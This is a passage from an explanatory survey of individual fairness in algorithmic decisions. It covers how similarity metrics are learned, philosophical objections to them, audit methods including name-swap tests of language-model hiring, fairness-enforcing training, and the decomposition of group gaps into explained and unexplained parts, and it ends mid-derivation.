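The question "Who is closer?" may be easy to answer, but few organisations have existing answers to it. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (2019) therefore explores learning a metric from absolute ratings, which may already exist from past judgements. Using existing ratings is cheaper than collecting new comparisons, but the resulting metric can reproduce the raters' prejudices, just as a credit model can reproduce those of loan officers.

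### Discounting the differences between comparable people

Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, start from the premise that people agree about fairness more often than they disagree, at least in many applications. They try to put that agreement into a Mahalanobis distance, which extends the weighted distance used for Ana and Ben:

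d(x, y) = √( (x − y)ᵀ K (x − y) ).

Here x and y are lists of numbers describing two people, and K is a table of weights. Its diagonal entries weight single characteristics, and the other entries weight combinations of characteristics. Mukherjee and colleagues use the square of this distance.

The first method, FACE, needs groups of examples that people regard as comparable for the task. In language processing, these might be pairs such as "he" and "she" or "king" and "queen". The algorithm finds the directions in which members of a group differ most and gives those directions zero weight. Suppose a program represents each word by two numbers, and the comparable pairs differ almost entirely in the first. If "nurse" is at (1.5, 3.0) and "surgeon" is at (−0.5, 3.2), the distance between them is about 2, and it falls to 0.2 when FACE discards the first number.

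FACE can also discard information that matters if the examples treated as comparable differ in other relevant ways. Mukherjee and colleagues proved an error bound with one part that shrinks as the number of examples grows and another, 1/(R − 1), that does not. R is the ratio of the variation due to protected characteristics to all other variation within the groups. The second part is 0.1 when R is 11, but it rises to 1 when R is 2, making the bound useless because the error can never exceed 1.

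The second method, EXPLORE, takes pairs of people labelled comparable or not. It chooses K so that the probability of the label "comparable" is close to 2/(1 + e^(d²)), which is 1 for identical people and falls towards 0 as the distance d between them grows. EXPLORE handles inconsistent examples better, but makes less use of large groups that really are comparable.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested both methods on word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words by how people use them. FACE learned from 1,200 popular baby names, on the grounds that all names should be treated alike in tasks such as résumé screening. EXPLORE learned from 50,000 pairs of names labelled comparable and 50,000 pairs of positive and negative words labelled incomparable. The best version of each made five of seven racist, sexist or other unwanted associations statistically insignificant, while keeping three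 harmless ones, such as flowers with pleasant words. The association of male names with careers and female names with family fell from 1.69 to 0.53 under FACE and 0.25 under EXPLORE. Neither method removed the association of mathematics with male terms and the arts with female ones.

Another test used census records of 48,842 people to predict who earned more than $50,000. Mukherjee and colleagues used income, not human judgments, to decide who was similar. They labelled a man and a woman comparable if their incomes were on the same side of $50,000, and any two people incomparable if their incomes were on different sides. A woman who earned $48,000 and a man who earned $52,000 for the same work would therefore count as incomparable, so pay discrimination in the records would become part of the metric.

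A model trained with this metric, without gender as an input, scored 99.3% for consistency when race and gender varied, compared with 86.5% for an ordinary model. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on high and low earners, was 78.9%, compared with the ordinary model's 82.9%. But the same training method with an earlier metric had already reached 98.4% consistency at the same accuracy, so the new metric improved consistency only slightly.

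### Learning weights from "is i more like j or k?"

Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, also learn a Mahalanobis distance, but use only comparisons and allow experts to make mistakes. They assume that experts answer according to the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of noisy comparisons. Asked whether i is more like j or k, an expert chooses k with probability

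e^(d(i,j)²) / ( e^(d(i,j)²) + e^(d(i,k)²) ).

If j and k are equally far from i, the expert is equally likely to choose either one. If their squared distances from i are 2 and 1, the expert chooses the closer person 73% of the time.

The algorithm uses gradient descent, which improves an estimate in small steps, to look for the K that makes the recorded answers most probable. A poor starting point could lead to a wrong answer, so Olson and colleagues first use the answers to estimate the distance between every pair, then derive a rough K from those distances to start from. They prove that if the true metric is a Mahalanobis distance and the data meet some statistical conditions, the error in the final K after T steps with n people is at most a constant times (e^(−T) + 1/n).

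The algorithm was tested on two synthetic datasets, each with 120 people and 20 features, and on real data about employment, credit card default and diabetes. For each dataset, a randomly generated metric served as the "true" one, and the experts' answers were simulated from it. The algorithm's estimates converged quickly to the true metric. A neural network was then trained to be fair under the estimated metric and checked under the true one. The check changes each person's data in ways that the metric treats as small but that are meant to increase the network's error, then averages the ratio of the new error to the old. All the ratios were between 0.996 and 1.007, where 1 means no change. The ratios under the estimated and true metrics differed by 0.14% to 0.60%, depending on the dataset.

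This is good evidence that the algorithm can recover a metric of the assumed kind, but the answers were simulated. The simulation used half of all possible questions, or about 840,000 answers for 120 people. That number is hard to reconcile with the claim that the data are reasonable to collect, though the method may work with far fewer answers. A network could also pass the fairness check by almost ignoring its inputs, since it would then score about 1 under any metric.

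The assumed form of the metric also matters. A Mahalanobis distance on raw income gives a gap of 10,000 euros the same weight between two poor applicants as between two rich ones. An arbiter might reasonably disagree with that weighting, and Ilvento's method does not assume that the metric has this form.

The scale is a less obvious difficulty, because doubling every distance doubles the differences in treatment that the Lipschitz condition allows. In the Bradley-Terry model, the scale depends on how consistently the experts judge who is more alike. A panel that rarely contradicts itself produces larger distances than one that often does, even if both put every pair in the same order. The experts' consistency doesn't justify allowing more unequal treatment, so a regulator would still have to set the scale.

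### Extending a few judgements to everyone

*FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025) starts with far less information. Its method works on graphs, which are networks of linked people or things. One test network, Cora, contains 2,708 scientific papers, and the method starts with 20 pairs of papers known to be similar, out of about 3.7 million possible pairs.

A neural network first learns to represent each item as a list of numbers, with a penalty when pairs known to be similar get different lists. A second model uses these lists to guess which other pairs are similar. In the tests, each round added the eight pairs this model rated most likely to be similar, plus two random pairs. The random pairs spread the fairness penalty to parts of the network where nobody had supplied judgements. After 15 rounds, the method produced representations that a classifier could use. Salganik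 and colleagues give a mathematical intuition for the method, but no guarantee that the added pairs are truly similar.

The tests used six networks, and the task was to sort items into classes. The F1 score measures classification performance from 0 to 1. Bias is the sum of the squared differences between the representations of each pair of test items, weighted by how similar the two items are.

| Network | F1, ordinary model | F1, FairExpand | Bias, ordinary model | Bias, FairExpand |
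|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthor | 0.92 | 0.78 | 32,624 | 2,780 |
| Amazon | 0.93 | 0.81 | 62,277 | 5,712 |
| Flickr | 0.51 | 0.42 | 10,506 | 41 |
| Pubmed | 0.87 | 0.86 | 2,094 | 1,425 |
| Cora | 0.86 | 0.85 | 360 | 261 |
| Citeseer | 0.76 | 0.76 | 111 | 77 |

Bias fell by about 30% on the last three networks with almost no loss in predictive performance, and by more than 90% on the others with a considerable loss. On Coauthor, penalising only the known pairs had already cut bias to 8,021, with an F1 of 0.88.

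The bias measure has the same weakness as the Lipschitz condition, because it is zero if every item gets the same representation. A rival method had a bias of 0.00 on Cora, but its F1 was 0.37. FairExpand's random pairs may lower bias partly in this way, by pulling together items that nobody had judged similar.

The "true" similarity in these tests was also a formula, the cosine of the angle between two items' lists of features. To address one objection, Salganik and colleagues used half the features to define similarity and the other half to classify, and bias still decreased on all six networks. But the experiment shows only that the method can extend a formula's similarity scores from a few pairs to many. Moral judgements may not extend as smoothly. Two applicants can have nearly identical records that differ in one fact an arbiter would consider decisive, such as a default caused by a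 hospital bill.

### Biased arbiters

Fleisher considers human arbiters a promising idea, because people may recognise unfairness without a theory of it. But he worries that they have implicit biases, which affect their judgements without their knowledge. Ilvento's arbiter is free only of explicit biases.

A larger panel does not solve this. Random errors tend to cancel out, but if every arbiter places minority applicants 0.1 too far from equally qualified majority applicants, the average of a thousand arbiters is still 0.1 too far. The theorem that Olson and colleagues proved has the same limit, because it covers random mistakes around a true metric, and a shared prejudice would become part of the metric that the algorithm recovers. Some psychologists dispute that these biases are implicit and suspect that people hide explicit ones, but Fleisher replies that a hidden prejudice would damage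 the metric just as much.

The best reply is that moral reasoning requires human judgement, and people can correct judgements without discarding them. The objection is therefore a strong reason not to rely on arbiters alone, but only a weak reason not to use them at all. Philosophers test their intuitions about cases against general principles and revise whichever seems less secure, a method called reflective equilibrium. A regulator could do something similar by checking a learned metric against group statistics, which may reveal a bias that no single comparison shows. Fleisher recommends this combination. Publishing the metric would also help, since Ana could challenge a large weight on credit history more easily than an arbiter's unexplained impression of her.

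### The moral judgement behind the metric

Fleisher's next objection would apply even to unbiased arbiters. He imagines two universities that use models to admit students likely to succeed. One model learns from past decisions that favoured white applicants. It predicts success accurately, because racism at the university and in the job market holds Black students back. The other university adds points to Black applicants' test scores to allow for possible bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Its metric places a Black applicant who scores 1250 close to a white applicant who scores 1400.

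Both models can satisfy the Lipschitz condition, each under a metric that takes race into account. The idea of similarity does not determine which metric is fair. Choosing the fair one requires first judging that the first university's use of race is unfair, which is why Fleisher considers similar treatment circular as a definition of fairness.

The legal scholar Peter Westen made this argument about equality in general in "The Empty Idea of Equality" (1982). Treating like people alike requires a rule for which differences matter. Westen argued that this rule already determines how to treat each person, so the appeal to equality adds nothing.

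Part of this argument does not apply to the Lipschitz condition. A metric determines who is alike but not how to treat them, so the condition adds a further constraint. Fleisher also discusses a reply in which the metric is built from people's moral judgements and the condition is used to find decisions that conflict with them. He finds this promising as a defence of the method's usefulness, but not of similar treatment as a definition of fairness. That seems right, because a regulator can use a metric to apply existing views about fairness consistently to thousands of applicants, but the Lipschitz condition does not supply those views.

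### Values without a common scale

Fleisher argues that no accurate metric can exist for some tasks. Suppose an admissions committee is choosing between Bridget and Claire, who have the same grades and the same SAT score of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity and Claire has won science competitions. The committee values both and cannot decide. If Claire retakes the test and scores 1320, her application is slightly better than before, but the committee may reasonably remain undecided.

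Suppose Alice is the ideal applicant, and that whenever the committee can't choose between two applicants, the two are equally far from Alice. Then Bridget is as far from Alice as both the old Claire and the new Claire are. But the new Claire is closer to Alice than the old Claire, which is a contradiction. Fleisher takes this to show that the committee's values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them all.

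The argument is valid, but a defender of metrics can reject the premise that indecision means equal distance from the ideal. Dwork and colleagues noted that a metric over several attributes need not measure quality. The committee could place Bridget 0.05 from both versions of Claire, and those versions 0.02 from each other. These distances are consistent and allow a small difference in treatment in either direction without implying that anyone is better.

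Fleisher could answer that 0.05 is still a precise number for a trade-off between charity and science that the committee cannot make precisely. But if the committee agrees only that the true distance is somewhere between 0.05 and 0.2, choosing 0.05 ensures that the model never treats the two people more differently than the committee would accept, though the limit may be stricter than necessary. Fleisher suggests replacing the metric with a partial ranking of similarity, which would avoid false precision but constrain treatment less.

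### Metrics that come from a model

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, raises two problems with trying to avoid human judgement by using a predictive model to set the metric. The model would identify the characteristics that best predict an outcome such as repayment and weight them by how well they predict it.

One problem with using a second model to supply the metric for testing the first is that somebody has to check that the second model is fair. Testing it with the Lipschitz condition would require another metric, and perhaps a third model, leading to a regress. A different fairness test would avoid the regress, but Eva asks why, if the Lipschitz condition is necessary for fairness, it should apply to one model and not the other. Using no test would mean trusting the second model blindly.

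Using a different test for the second model is easier to defend than Eva allows. That model produces distances and does not grant or refuse loans, so it is not obvious that the same condition should apply to it. A regulator could require, for instance, that the metric put twins who differ only in gender at distance 0. But the regulator would have to make a moral judgement to choose that test, so the regress would still end in human judgement.

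The other problem is that several models can be equally accurate while relying on different characteristics. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect. One model might predict repayment from income and another from length of credit history. Ana and Ben would then be similar under the first model but not the second, and because the models are equally accurate, accuracy gives no reason to prefer either.

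Dwork and colleagues had suggested letting people help choose the metric that applies to them. Eva replies that many people would have no preference among the candidate metrics, and that some might choose badly. A member of an ethnic minority who is optimistic about race relations might pick a metric that cannot detect racial bias, so a biased model would pass as fair. Eva also doubts that experts could choose in a principled way, and prefers to compare groups instead of individuals.

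When metrics tie in accuracy, the regulator can choose the one with the best moral justification without giving up any predictive power. The regulator could instead require the model to respect every candidate metric by using the smallest distance for each pair. Ana would then have to get nearly the same chance as Ben. This is a reasonable precaution with two or three metrics, but with hundreds, almost every pair of applicants might be close under at least one of them, and the lender would have to treat nearly everyone the same.

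## Testing and enforcing similar treatment

A regulator who has chosen a metric still needs a way to check a working model against it. Many auditors see only final decisions, not the probabilities behind them, which limits what they can learn from comparing every pair of applicants. The usual tests therefore compare one person with a group of similar applicants, or submit the same application twice with one detail changed.

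### Situation testing

Investigators have long tested landlords and employers by sending two people who differ only in, say, ethnicity to apply for the same flat or job. Lawyers call this situation testing. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini (2011) adapted it to records of past decisions by having a computer search them for real applicants who resemble the complainant.

Suppose a bank has rejected a woman. The computer measures her distance from every other applicant, using only non-protected characteristics, and picks out the k men and the k women nearest to her. It then subtracts the bank's acceptance rate for these women from its rate for these men. If k = 4 and the bank accepted three of the men and one of the women, the difference is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. An auditor using a threshold of 0.3 would flag her case as possible discrimination.

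The comparison with other women rules out a mistake or bad luck as the explanation. If the bank had also accepted three of the four women, either of those might explain her rejection, but her gender would not.

Eight neighbours are weak evidence. If the bank had decided all eight cases by coin toss, a gap of at least 0.5 in the men's favour would still occur about 14% of the time. With 30 neighbours of each sex, it would occur less than once in 10,000 times. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) gives 30 as a common number in tests that do not involve algorithms, and uses between 15 and 250 in its experiments. But a larger neighbourhood includes people who are less alike. If only ten of the 30 men have records like hers, the other twenty are poor comparisons.

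The result also depends on which characteristics count towards the distance. The redlining bank looked only at addresses and approved 53% of white and 24% of non-white applicants. Suppose incomes and credit histories are the same in both districts. If the address has a large weight, the applicants most similar to a rejected applicant all live in the same district as that applicant. The bank approves both races at the same rate there, so the expected gap is zero. If the address has no weight, the expected gap is 0.28, just under the threshold of 0.3. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023) compared a female applicant with men who resemble her as she would have been if she were a man, and found more cases than the standard test did.

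### The consistency score

Situation testing answers one complaint at a time. Zemel and colleagues (2013) proposed a single score for a whole model:

consistency = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ | ŷᵢ − (1/k) Σⱼ ŷⱼ |,

where ŷᵢ is the prediction for person i, n is the number of people, and the inner sum runs over the k people nearest to i. In words, the score is 1 minus the average gap between a person's prediction and the average prediction for that person's neighbours. AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, uses five neighbours by default. According to *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023), Zemel and colleagues found the neighbours by Manhattan distance, which simply adds up the differences in each characteristic. That choice avoids the work of building a metric, but it still gives every characteristic a weight, which depends on the scale of the data.

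*iFair* (2018) corrected a small error in the original formula and compared each person with every neighbour separately, rather than with the neighbours' average. This matters when the predictions are probabilities. If someone has a prediction of 0.5 and their two neighbours have 0.1 and 0.9, the formula above counts that person as perfectly consistent, because the neighbours' average is also 0.5. Under the *iFair* version, the same person is 0.4 away from each neighbour.

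Neither version detects complete segregation. In Žliobaitė's fully segregated town, everybody gets the same decision as all their neighbours, so consistency is 1, even though the groups' approval rates differ by 100 percentage points. A bank that redlines less thoroughly, approving a random 60% of applicants in the north and a random 20% in the south, has a consistency of only about 0.6.

The score also depends on how many people a model accepts. When decisions are yes or no, each person contributes the share of neighbours who got the same decision. A lottery that accepts 5% of applicants scores about 0.905, because most people lose and so do most of their neighbours, while a lottery that accepts half scores 0.5. Yet both lotteries satisfy the Lipschitz condition, because each gives everyone the same chance of acceptance.

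In *Beyond Consistency*, Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu (2025) worried that averaging hides what happens to individuals and that the score is sensitive to the metric, as *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* notes. They keep a separate score cᵢ for each person, which for firm decisions is the share of that person's neighbours with the same decision, and summarise these scores in two ways. The Proportional Consistency Score is the share of people whose cᵢ reaches a threshold δ. Balanced Conditioned Consistency is the sum of those people's scores divided by the total number of people.

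Suppose a lender decides on ten applicants, and an auditor compares each with five neighbours and sets δ at 0.5. Under one model, each applicant gets the same decision as four of their five neighbours. Under another, the seven accepted applicants get the same decision as all five, while the three rejected applicants match only two, two and one of theirs. Average consistency is 0.8 for both models, but the Proportional Consistency Score falls from 1 under the first to 0.7 under the second, and Balanced Conditioned Consistency falls from 0.8 to 0.7. The auditor can also identify the three rejected applicants who have grounds for complaint.

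It would matter if all three were women. Ben-David and colleagues adapt scores of this kind to measure how harm is distributed between subgroups, while keeping the evidence about each individual. That would help someone choosing between two imperfect models. But none of the scores based on neighbours detects the segregated town, because everyone there has a cᵢ of 1.

*Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* applies the measures to an ordinary model that uses census data to predict who earns more than $50,000. With five neighbours, average consistency is 0.893 and the Proportional Consistency Score is 0.914, so about 9% of people received a prediction opposite to that of most of their neighbours. With 15 neighbours, average consistency for the same model falls to 0.866.

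### Changing only the name

An auditor who can run the model can submit the same application to it again under another name, which investigators could never do with a human decision-maker. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the method to an experiment by the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan, who sent employers identical résumés under different names to measure the effect of race. The design suits language models, which read free text, because the auditor doesn't have to measure how similar two résumés are, only decide that the name should not matter. New York City law requires bias audits of automated hiring tools.

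*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports one of the largest such tests, covering 14 language models for race and 13 for gender, with more than 24,000 paired postings per model. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, called back applicants with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than applicants with Black-sounding names, and men 1.92 points more often than women. Every model from 2024 or later either showed no significant racial gap or favoured Black applicants by 0.37 to 3.01 points. On gender, the newer models favoured women or showed no gap. OpenAI's models went from favouring White applicants in 2023 to favouring Black applicants by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed no racial gap in 2026.

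A vendor therefore cannot rely on an audit of last year's model. The gaps are also small, so detecting them takes a large sample. If 5% of pairs get different answers, 24,000 pairs give a standard error of about 0.14 points. With 500 pairs, the standard error would be about one point, and the auditor could not distinguish most gaps of this size from chance.

This may partly explain the null result in a study by Vohra and Ravikiran, described in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). They tested applications in hiring, lending and medical triage that differed only by name. None of their 36 preregistered comparisons remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. Without that correction, chance alone would produce about two significant results at the usual 5% level. Whether the model rated or ranked applicants affected the results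 about as much as the names did.

An average gap of zero between groups does not show that a model meets the similar-treatment condition, which applies to individuals. Suppose a model that always gives the same answer to the same text reads 1,000 résumés, each once under a White-sounding name and once under a Black-sounding name. If it calls back only the White-sounding name for 50 résumés and only the Black-sounding name for another 50, the average gap is zero, but changing the name changed the result for 100 résumés.

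*Bias in the Tails* (2026) examined AI summaries of résumés, which recruiters or other AI systems may read instead of the original. The experiment used 1,073 résumés for 232 job titles and nearly a million summaries, with names that varied by race and gender. The evaluative wording changed with the name, but no group had a consistent advantage. Standard audits would miss this because they look for differences in a consistent direction. Many language models also give varying answers to identical text, so an auditor has to submit each résumé several times with the same name to show that the name is responsible for a difference.

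A name is also only one signal of race or sex. According to the pain-management study, Tonneau and colleagues used 14.8 million prompts to compare different cues for the same group, and found that the cues changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. Both the size and the direction of the measured bias depended on the cue. Other work in the same review found racist decisions based on dialect alone, and found that the prose of a résumé can reveal identity even after identifying details are removed. A model that ignores the name may therefore still respond to the way an applicant writes. Swapping the name can also produce an implausible applicant, such as a résumé that lists a women's college and a women's football team under a man's name. Critics doubt that changing only one trait is a meaningful comparison at all.

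The name test is a good way to find direct discrimination, but it can't reliably rule out indirect discrimination. The redlining bank would pass it, just as it passes the twin test. The name test also doesn't cover applicants who are similar but not identical.

### Training against the worst counterpart

A developer whose model fails such a test can change the training data, the training procedure or the finished model's outputs. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini proposed changing the training data by reversing the decisions that situation testing had flagged. iFlipper, a method by Zhang and colleagues (2023), also changes recorded outcomes so that similar people more often have the same outcome.

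Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019) changed the training procedure instead. Their method, SenSR, looks for each person's worst counterpart, a version of the person that is close under the metric but on which the model does badly. In simplified form, it chooses the model M that minimises

the average over people of max { loss(M(x′), y) : d(x, x′) ≤ ε },

where y is the person's true outcome, loss measures the error of a prediction and ε is how far the search may go.

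The redlining bank shows why this works. Suppose the metric gives the address no weight, so the search can change any applicant's address without adding to the measured distance. For an applicant who repaid a loan, the worst address is in the south, where the model gives a 20% chance of approval. For one who defaulted, the worst address is in the north, where the chance is 60%. The address is therefore always misleading during training, and the model learns to ignore it. Unlike a name swap, the method can remove the influence of a proxy if the metric discounts it.

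SenSeI, a later method by Yurochkin and Sun (2020), keeps the ordinary loss and adds a penalty for the largest difference in output between a person and any close counterpart. For the redlining bank, that difference is 0.4 whether or not the applicant repaid.

### Smoothing over a similarity graph

Retraining is not always possible, for example when a bank buys its model from a supplier. Petersen and colleagues (2021) developed a way to correct the finished outputs. They build a graph that links similar people, with a weight wᵢⱼ that is larger the more alike i and j are. The new predictions fᵢ should stay close to the model's predictions ŷᵢ but also close to each other along the links. One version minimises

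Σᵢ (fᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ Σ wᵢⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ)²,

where the second sum runs over linked pairs and λ sets the strength of the smoothing.

For two linked applicants with predictions of 0.9 and 0.5, a weight of 1 and λ = 1, the solution is about 0.77 and 0.63. Their difference falls from 0.4 to 0.13, but their average stays at 0.7. Smoothing also preserves the average prediction of any group with no links to people outside it. In the segregated town, if the graph links only people in the same neighbourhood, the gap between the neighbourhoods' average predictions therefore stays the same.

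A developer can also use the second sum as a penalty during training. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, from October 2026, compares this pairwise penalty with a weaker one that looks only at the difference between each person's prediction and a weighted average for the neighbourhood:

rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ f(xⱼ).

The weights Pᵢⱼ add up to 1 and are larger for closer neighbours. If the Lipschitz condition holds with constant c for all pairs up to τ apart, no rᵢ can exceed cτ. The reverse does not hold, because a neighbour with a higher prediction can cancel out one with a lower prediction.

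The table gives results for the census data. A prediction counts as a violation here if it differs from the neighbourhood average by more than 0.005 (half a percentage point).

| Method | Balanced accuracy | People with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| SenSR | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| SenSeI | 71.0% | 19.4% |
| iFlipper, medium strength | 75.8% | 55.6% |
| Pairwise penalty | 73.5% | 18.0% |
| Neighbourhood-average penalty | 73.7% | 18.1% |

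The strength of the last two methods was chosen to bring their violation rates close to SenSeI's. At that level, the neighbourhood-average penalty is 2.7 points more accurate than SenSeI, but only 0.2 points more accurate than the pairwise penalty. The comparison also favours the neighbourhood-average penalty, because it penalises the same deviation that is used to measure violations.

A fairer check is the average difference between the predictions for two linked people. On the census data, the strongest neighbourhood-average penalty reduced this difference from 0.262 to 0.197. The AUC fell only slightly, from 0.877 to 0.874. Here, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen high earner gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen low earner. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, the difference between linked people fell much further, from 0.280 to 0.089, but the AUC dropped from 0.674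 to 0.618. Since guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, the model lost about a third of its advantage over guessing.

In the census result, averaging also hid differences between linked people. Under the strongest penalty, predictions were on average only 0.014 away from the neighbourhood average, but those for linked people still differed by 0.197. One likely reason is that differences in opposite directions cancel out when averaged. Another is that everyone counts as one of their own neighbours, which reduces the measured deviation, especially for people with few links.

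Light smoothing can improve accuracy, plausibly because it removes noise. In a test on the salaries of 10,000 employees, a light neighbourhood-average penalty lowered the root-mean-square error from 5,252 (with no penalty) to 5,097 and cut the differences between linked people by 11%. The weakest pairwise penalty tested cut those differences by 60% but raised the error to 10,749.

Protecting the people with the largest deviations makes predictions less accurate on average. A version of the penalty that counts all deviations in proportion to their size left 7.6% of employees with a deviation above 0.05 (on a logarithmic scale of pay), with an average error of 8,237. A version that concentrates on the largest deviation left only 1.3% above that threshold, but the average error rose to 10,945.

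The method also requires changing the data before training. The experimenters removed the main directions in which the averages of protected groups differed. Every model in the comparison used the altered data, so the results do not show any accuracy lost in this step.

Some people also have nobody similar enough to be compared with. In a small medical dataset used to predict mortality, a quarter of the patients had no neighbour within the chosen distance. Their deviation is automatically zero, so a careless auditor would count them as fairly treated. People with unusual records are the most likely to have no neighbours, and they may also be the most likely to receive odd predictions.

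Even when neighbours exist, two reasonable measures can identify different people. Ranking people by deviation from the neighbourhood average correlated at only 0.26 with ranking them by Waller's score on the census data, and at about zero on COMPAS. One person in the census data had a perfect score on Waller's measure because all five nearest neighbours received the same yes-or-no prediction, yet that person's predicted probability deviated from the neighbourhood average by more than 99.7% of the others' did. Both measures improved for the models as a whole when the penalty increased, so they can help a developer choose between models, but they are much less reliable as evidence that a model wronged a particular applicant.

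### Certified training

None of these methods can rule out an untested counterpart who would get a very different prediction. SenSR searches for the worst one but can miss it. A certificate of individual fairness is a proof that nobody within a given distance of a person can receive a prediction that differs from that person's by more than a given amount.

One common method calculates the range of scores that a person's counterparts could receive, which avoids searching through them individually. Ana, the applicant with an income of 0.6 and a credit history of 0.2, gets a score of 0.34 from a model that computes 0.5 × income + 0.2 × history. If her counterparts may differ from her by up to 0.1 in income and 0.2 in history, their scores must lie between 0.25 and 0.43, so none can be more than 0.09 away from hers.

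In a neural network, the computer repeats this calculation for every unit in every layer, and the ranges become too wide. Suppose two units both output Ana's income and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0. But if her income can be between 0.5 and 0.7, the calculation gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2, because it treats the two units as if they could vary independently. The method therefore never certifies an unfair model, but it can fail to certify a fair one. More exact calculations are possible but require much more computation. *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness* (Wicker, Piratla and Weller, 2023) introduced an approximation that exponentially reduces the computation needed for such guarantees.

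Certified training adds the calculated range to the quantity the algorithm minimises, so the model learns to keep the range narrow. Because the calculated range is usually too wide, the model has to be smoother than the limit requires, which can make it less accurate. Zhang and Sun (2025) developed a related approach, correct-by-construction training, which itself guarantees that the finished model is fair. Either guarantee is useful when a single violation would be serious, but it holds only for the chosen metric and distance.

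### Imitating accepted applicants

Enforcing similar treatment can change how applicants behave. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Independent Manipulation* that if similar people must get the same decision, applicants can succeed by imitating anyone who was accepted. Someone who wants a loan can make their record look like that of one person who got a loan, for instance by temporarily inflating their reported income, without knowing the bank's rule.

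In Lv and colleagues' model, an applicant weighs the benefit of being accepted against what it would take to change their record, then brings the record within a distance δ of an accepted person's. The applicant's response depends on both the decision rule and which accepted people they can see, whereas earlier models of such manipulation included only the decision rule. Lv and colleagues simulate this imitation, randomly vary which accepted people are visible, and train the classifier on the altered records. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, this made decisions more consistent and reduced the distortions caused by imitation.

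Their version of the condition requires the same firm decision for everyone within δ of each other, but the incentive would remain under the Lipschitz condition, because an applicant who gets to within 0.1 of someone with a 90% chance is entitled to at least an 80% chance. A regulator can reduce this incentive by giving more weight in the metric to characteristics that are hard to fake, such as several years of repayment records. That would also make it harder for people like Ana, whose credit history is short for an innocent reason, to count as similar to applicants with long ones.

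## Splitting a group difference into explained and unexplained parts

Tests of similar treatment detect nothing wrong in Žliobaitė's fully segregated town, so an auditor there has to compare the two groups and decide how much of the difference between them is justified. Žliobaitė's definition leaves this amount, e\*, unspecified, but she had already helped develop a way to calculate it. *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, 2011) divides the gap between two groups into a part that an explanatory characteristic accounts for and a remainder, the unexplained difference. An explanatory characteristic is a non-protected characteristic, such as working hours in a pay decision, that lawmakers or experts have accepted as a legitimate reason for a difference between groups.

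Earlier methods aimed for statistical parity. Žliobaitė and colleagues objected that this overcorrects when the groups differ in something relevant. If women work fewer hours than men on average, a model that predicts the same average salary for both groups has to predict higher salaries for women than for men who work the same hours.

### A model of biased decisions

The method assumes that people discriminate in a particular way. A decision-maker first gives each candidate an honest score for merit, G(X), based only on non-protected characteristics. The decision-maker then adds a fixed amount b if the candidate is a man, subtracts b if the candidate is a woman, and accepts everyone whose adjusted score is above a threshold θ:

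accept a man if G(X) + b > θ, and a woman if G(X) − b > θ.

Žliobaitė and colleagues simulated university admissions. Applicants take a test, with scores spread evenly from 1 to 100, and need an adjusted score above 70 to get in. Medicine is competitive, so its applicants lose 10 points, while applicants to computer science gain 10. The interviewers then add 5 points for men and subtract 5 for women. As a result, men need a test score above 75 to get into medicine and women need one above 85, whereas everyone would need one above 80 without the interviewers' bias.

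This kind of bias changes outcomes only near the threshold. A woman who scores 95 still gets into medicine, and one who scores 50 would have been rejected without the bias. In medicine, only women who score between 81 and 85 lose places, and only men who score between 76 and 80 gain them. Žliobaitė and colleagues consider this consistent with experiments on how people discriminate. This model does not describe an employer who turns down every woman, however good she is.

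### The formula and two admissions examples

Suppose that 1,000 women and 1,000 men apply to this university, and that 80% of the women choose medicine and 80% of the men choose computer science. The table shows how many get in with and without the interviewers' bias.

| | Women, medicine | Men, medicine | Women, computer science | Men, computer science | All women | All men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
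| Applicants | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accepted without bias | 160 (20%) | 40 (20%) | 80 (40%) | 320 (40%) | 240 (24%) | 360 (36%) |
| Accepted with bias | 120 (15%) | 50 (25%) | 70 (35%) | 360 (45%) | 190 (19%) | 410 (41%) |

Even without bias, men are 12 percentage points more likely to be admitted, because more women apply to the harder programme. If the choice of programme counts as explanatory, it explains this entire gap. With bias, the gap is 22 points, and the task is to find out how much of it the choice of programme explains.

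Call the programmes e₁ and e₂. All applicants to one programme form a stratum, a set of people with the same value of the explanatory characteristic. Write P(eᵢ|m) and P(eᵢ|f) for the shares of men and women who apply to programme eᵢ, and P\*(+|eᵢ) for the acceptance rate that the programme would have had if it had treated the sexes equally. The explained part of the gap is

D_explained = Σᵢ P\*(+|eᵢ) · [P(eᵢ|m) − P(eᵢ|f)],

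and the unexplained part is the rest:

D_unexplained = P(+|m) − P(+|f) − D_explained.

P\* is not in the records, because the university never did treat the sexes equally. Žliobaitė and colleagues estimate it as the simple average of the men's and the women's rates. In medicine, the average of 25% and 15% is 20%, and in computer science, the average of 45% and 35% is 40%. The explained part is then

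0.2 × (0.2 − 0.8) + 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.12,

or 12 points, which leaves 10 points unexplained. The estimated rates are exactly the ones in the unbiased row of the table.

A little algebra gives another way to read the result. With averaged rates, the unexplained difference equals

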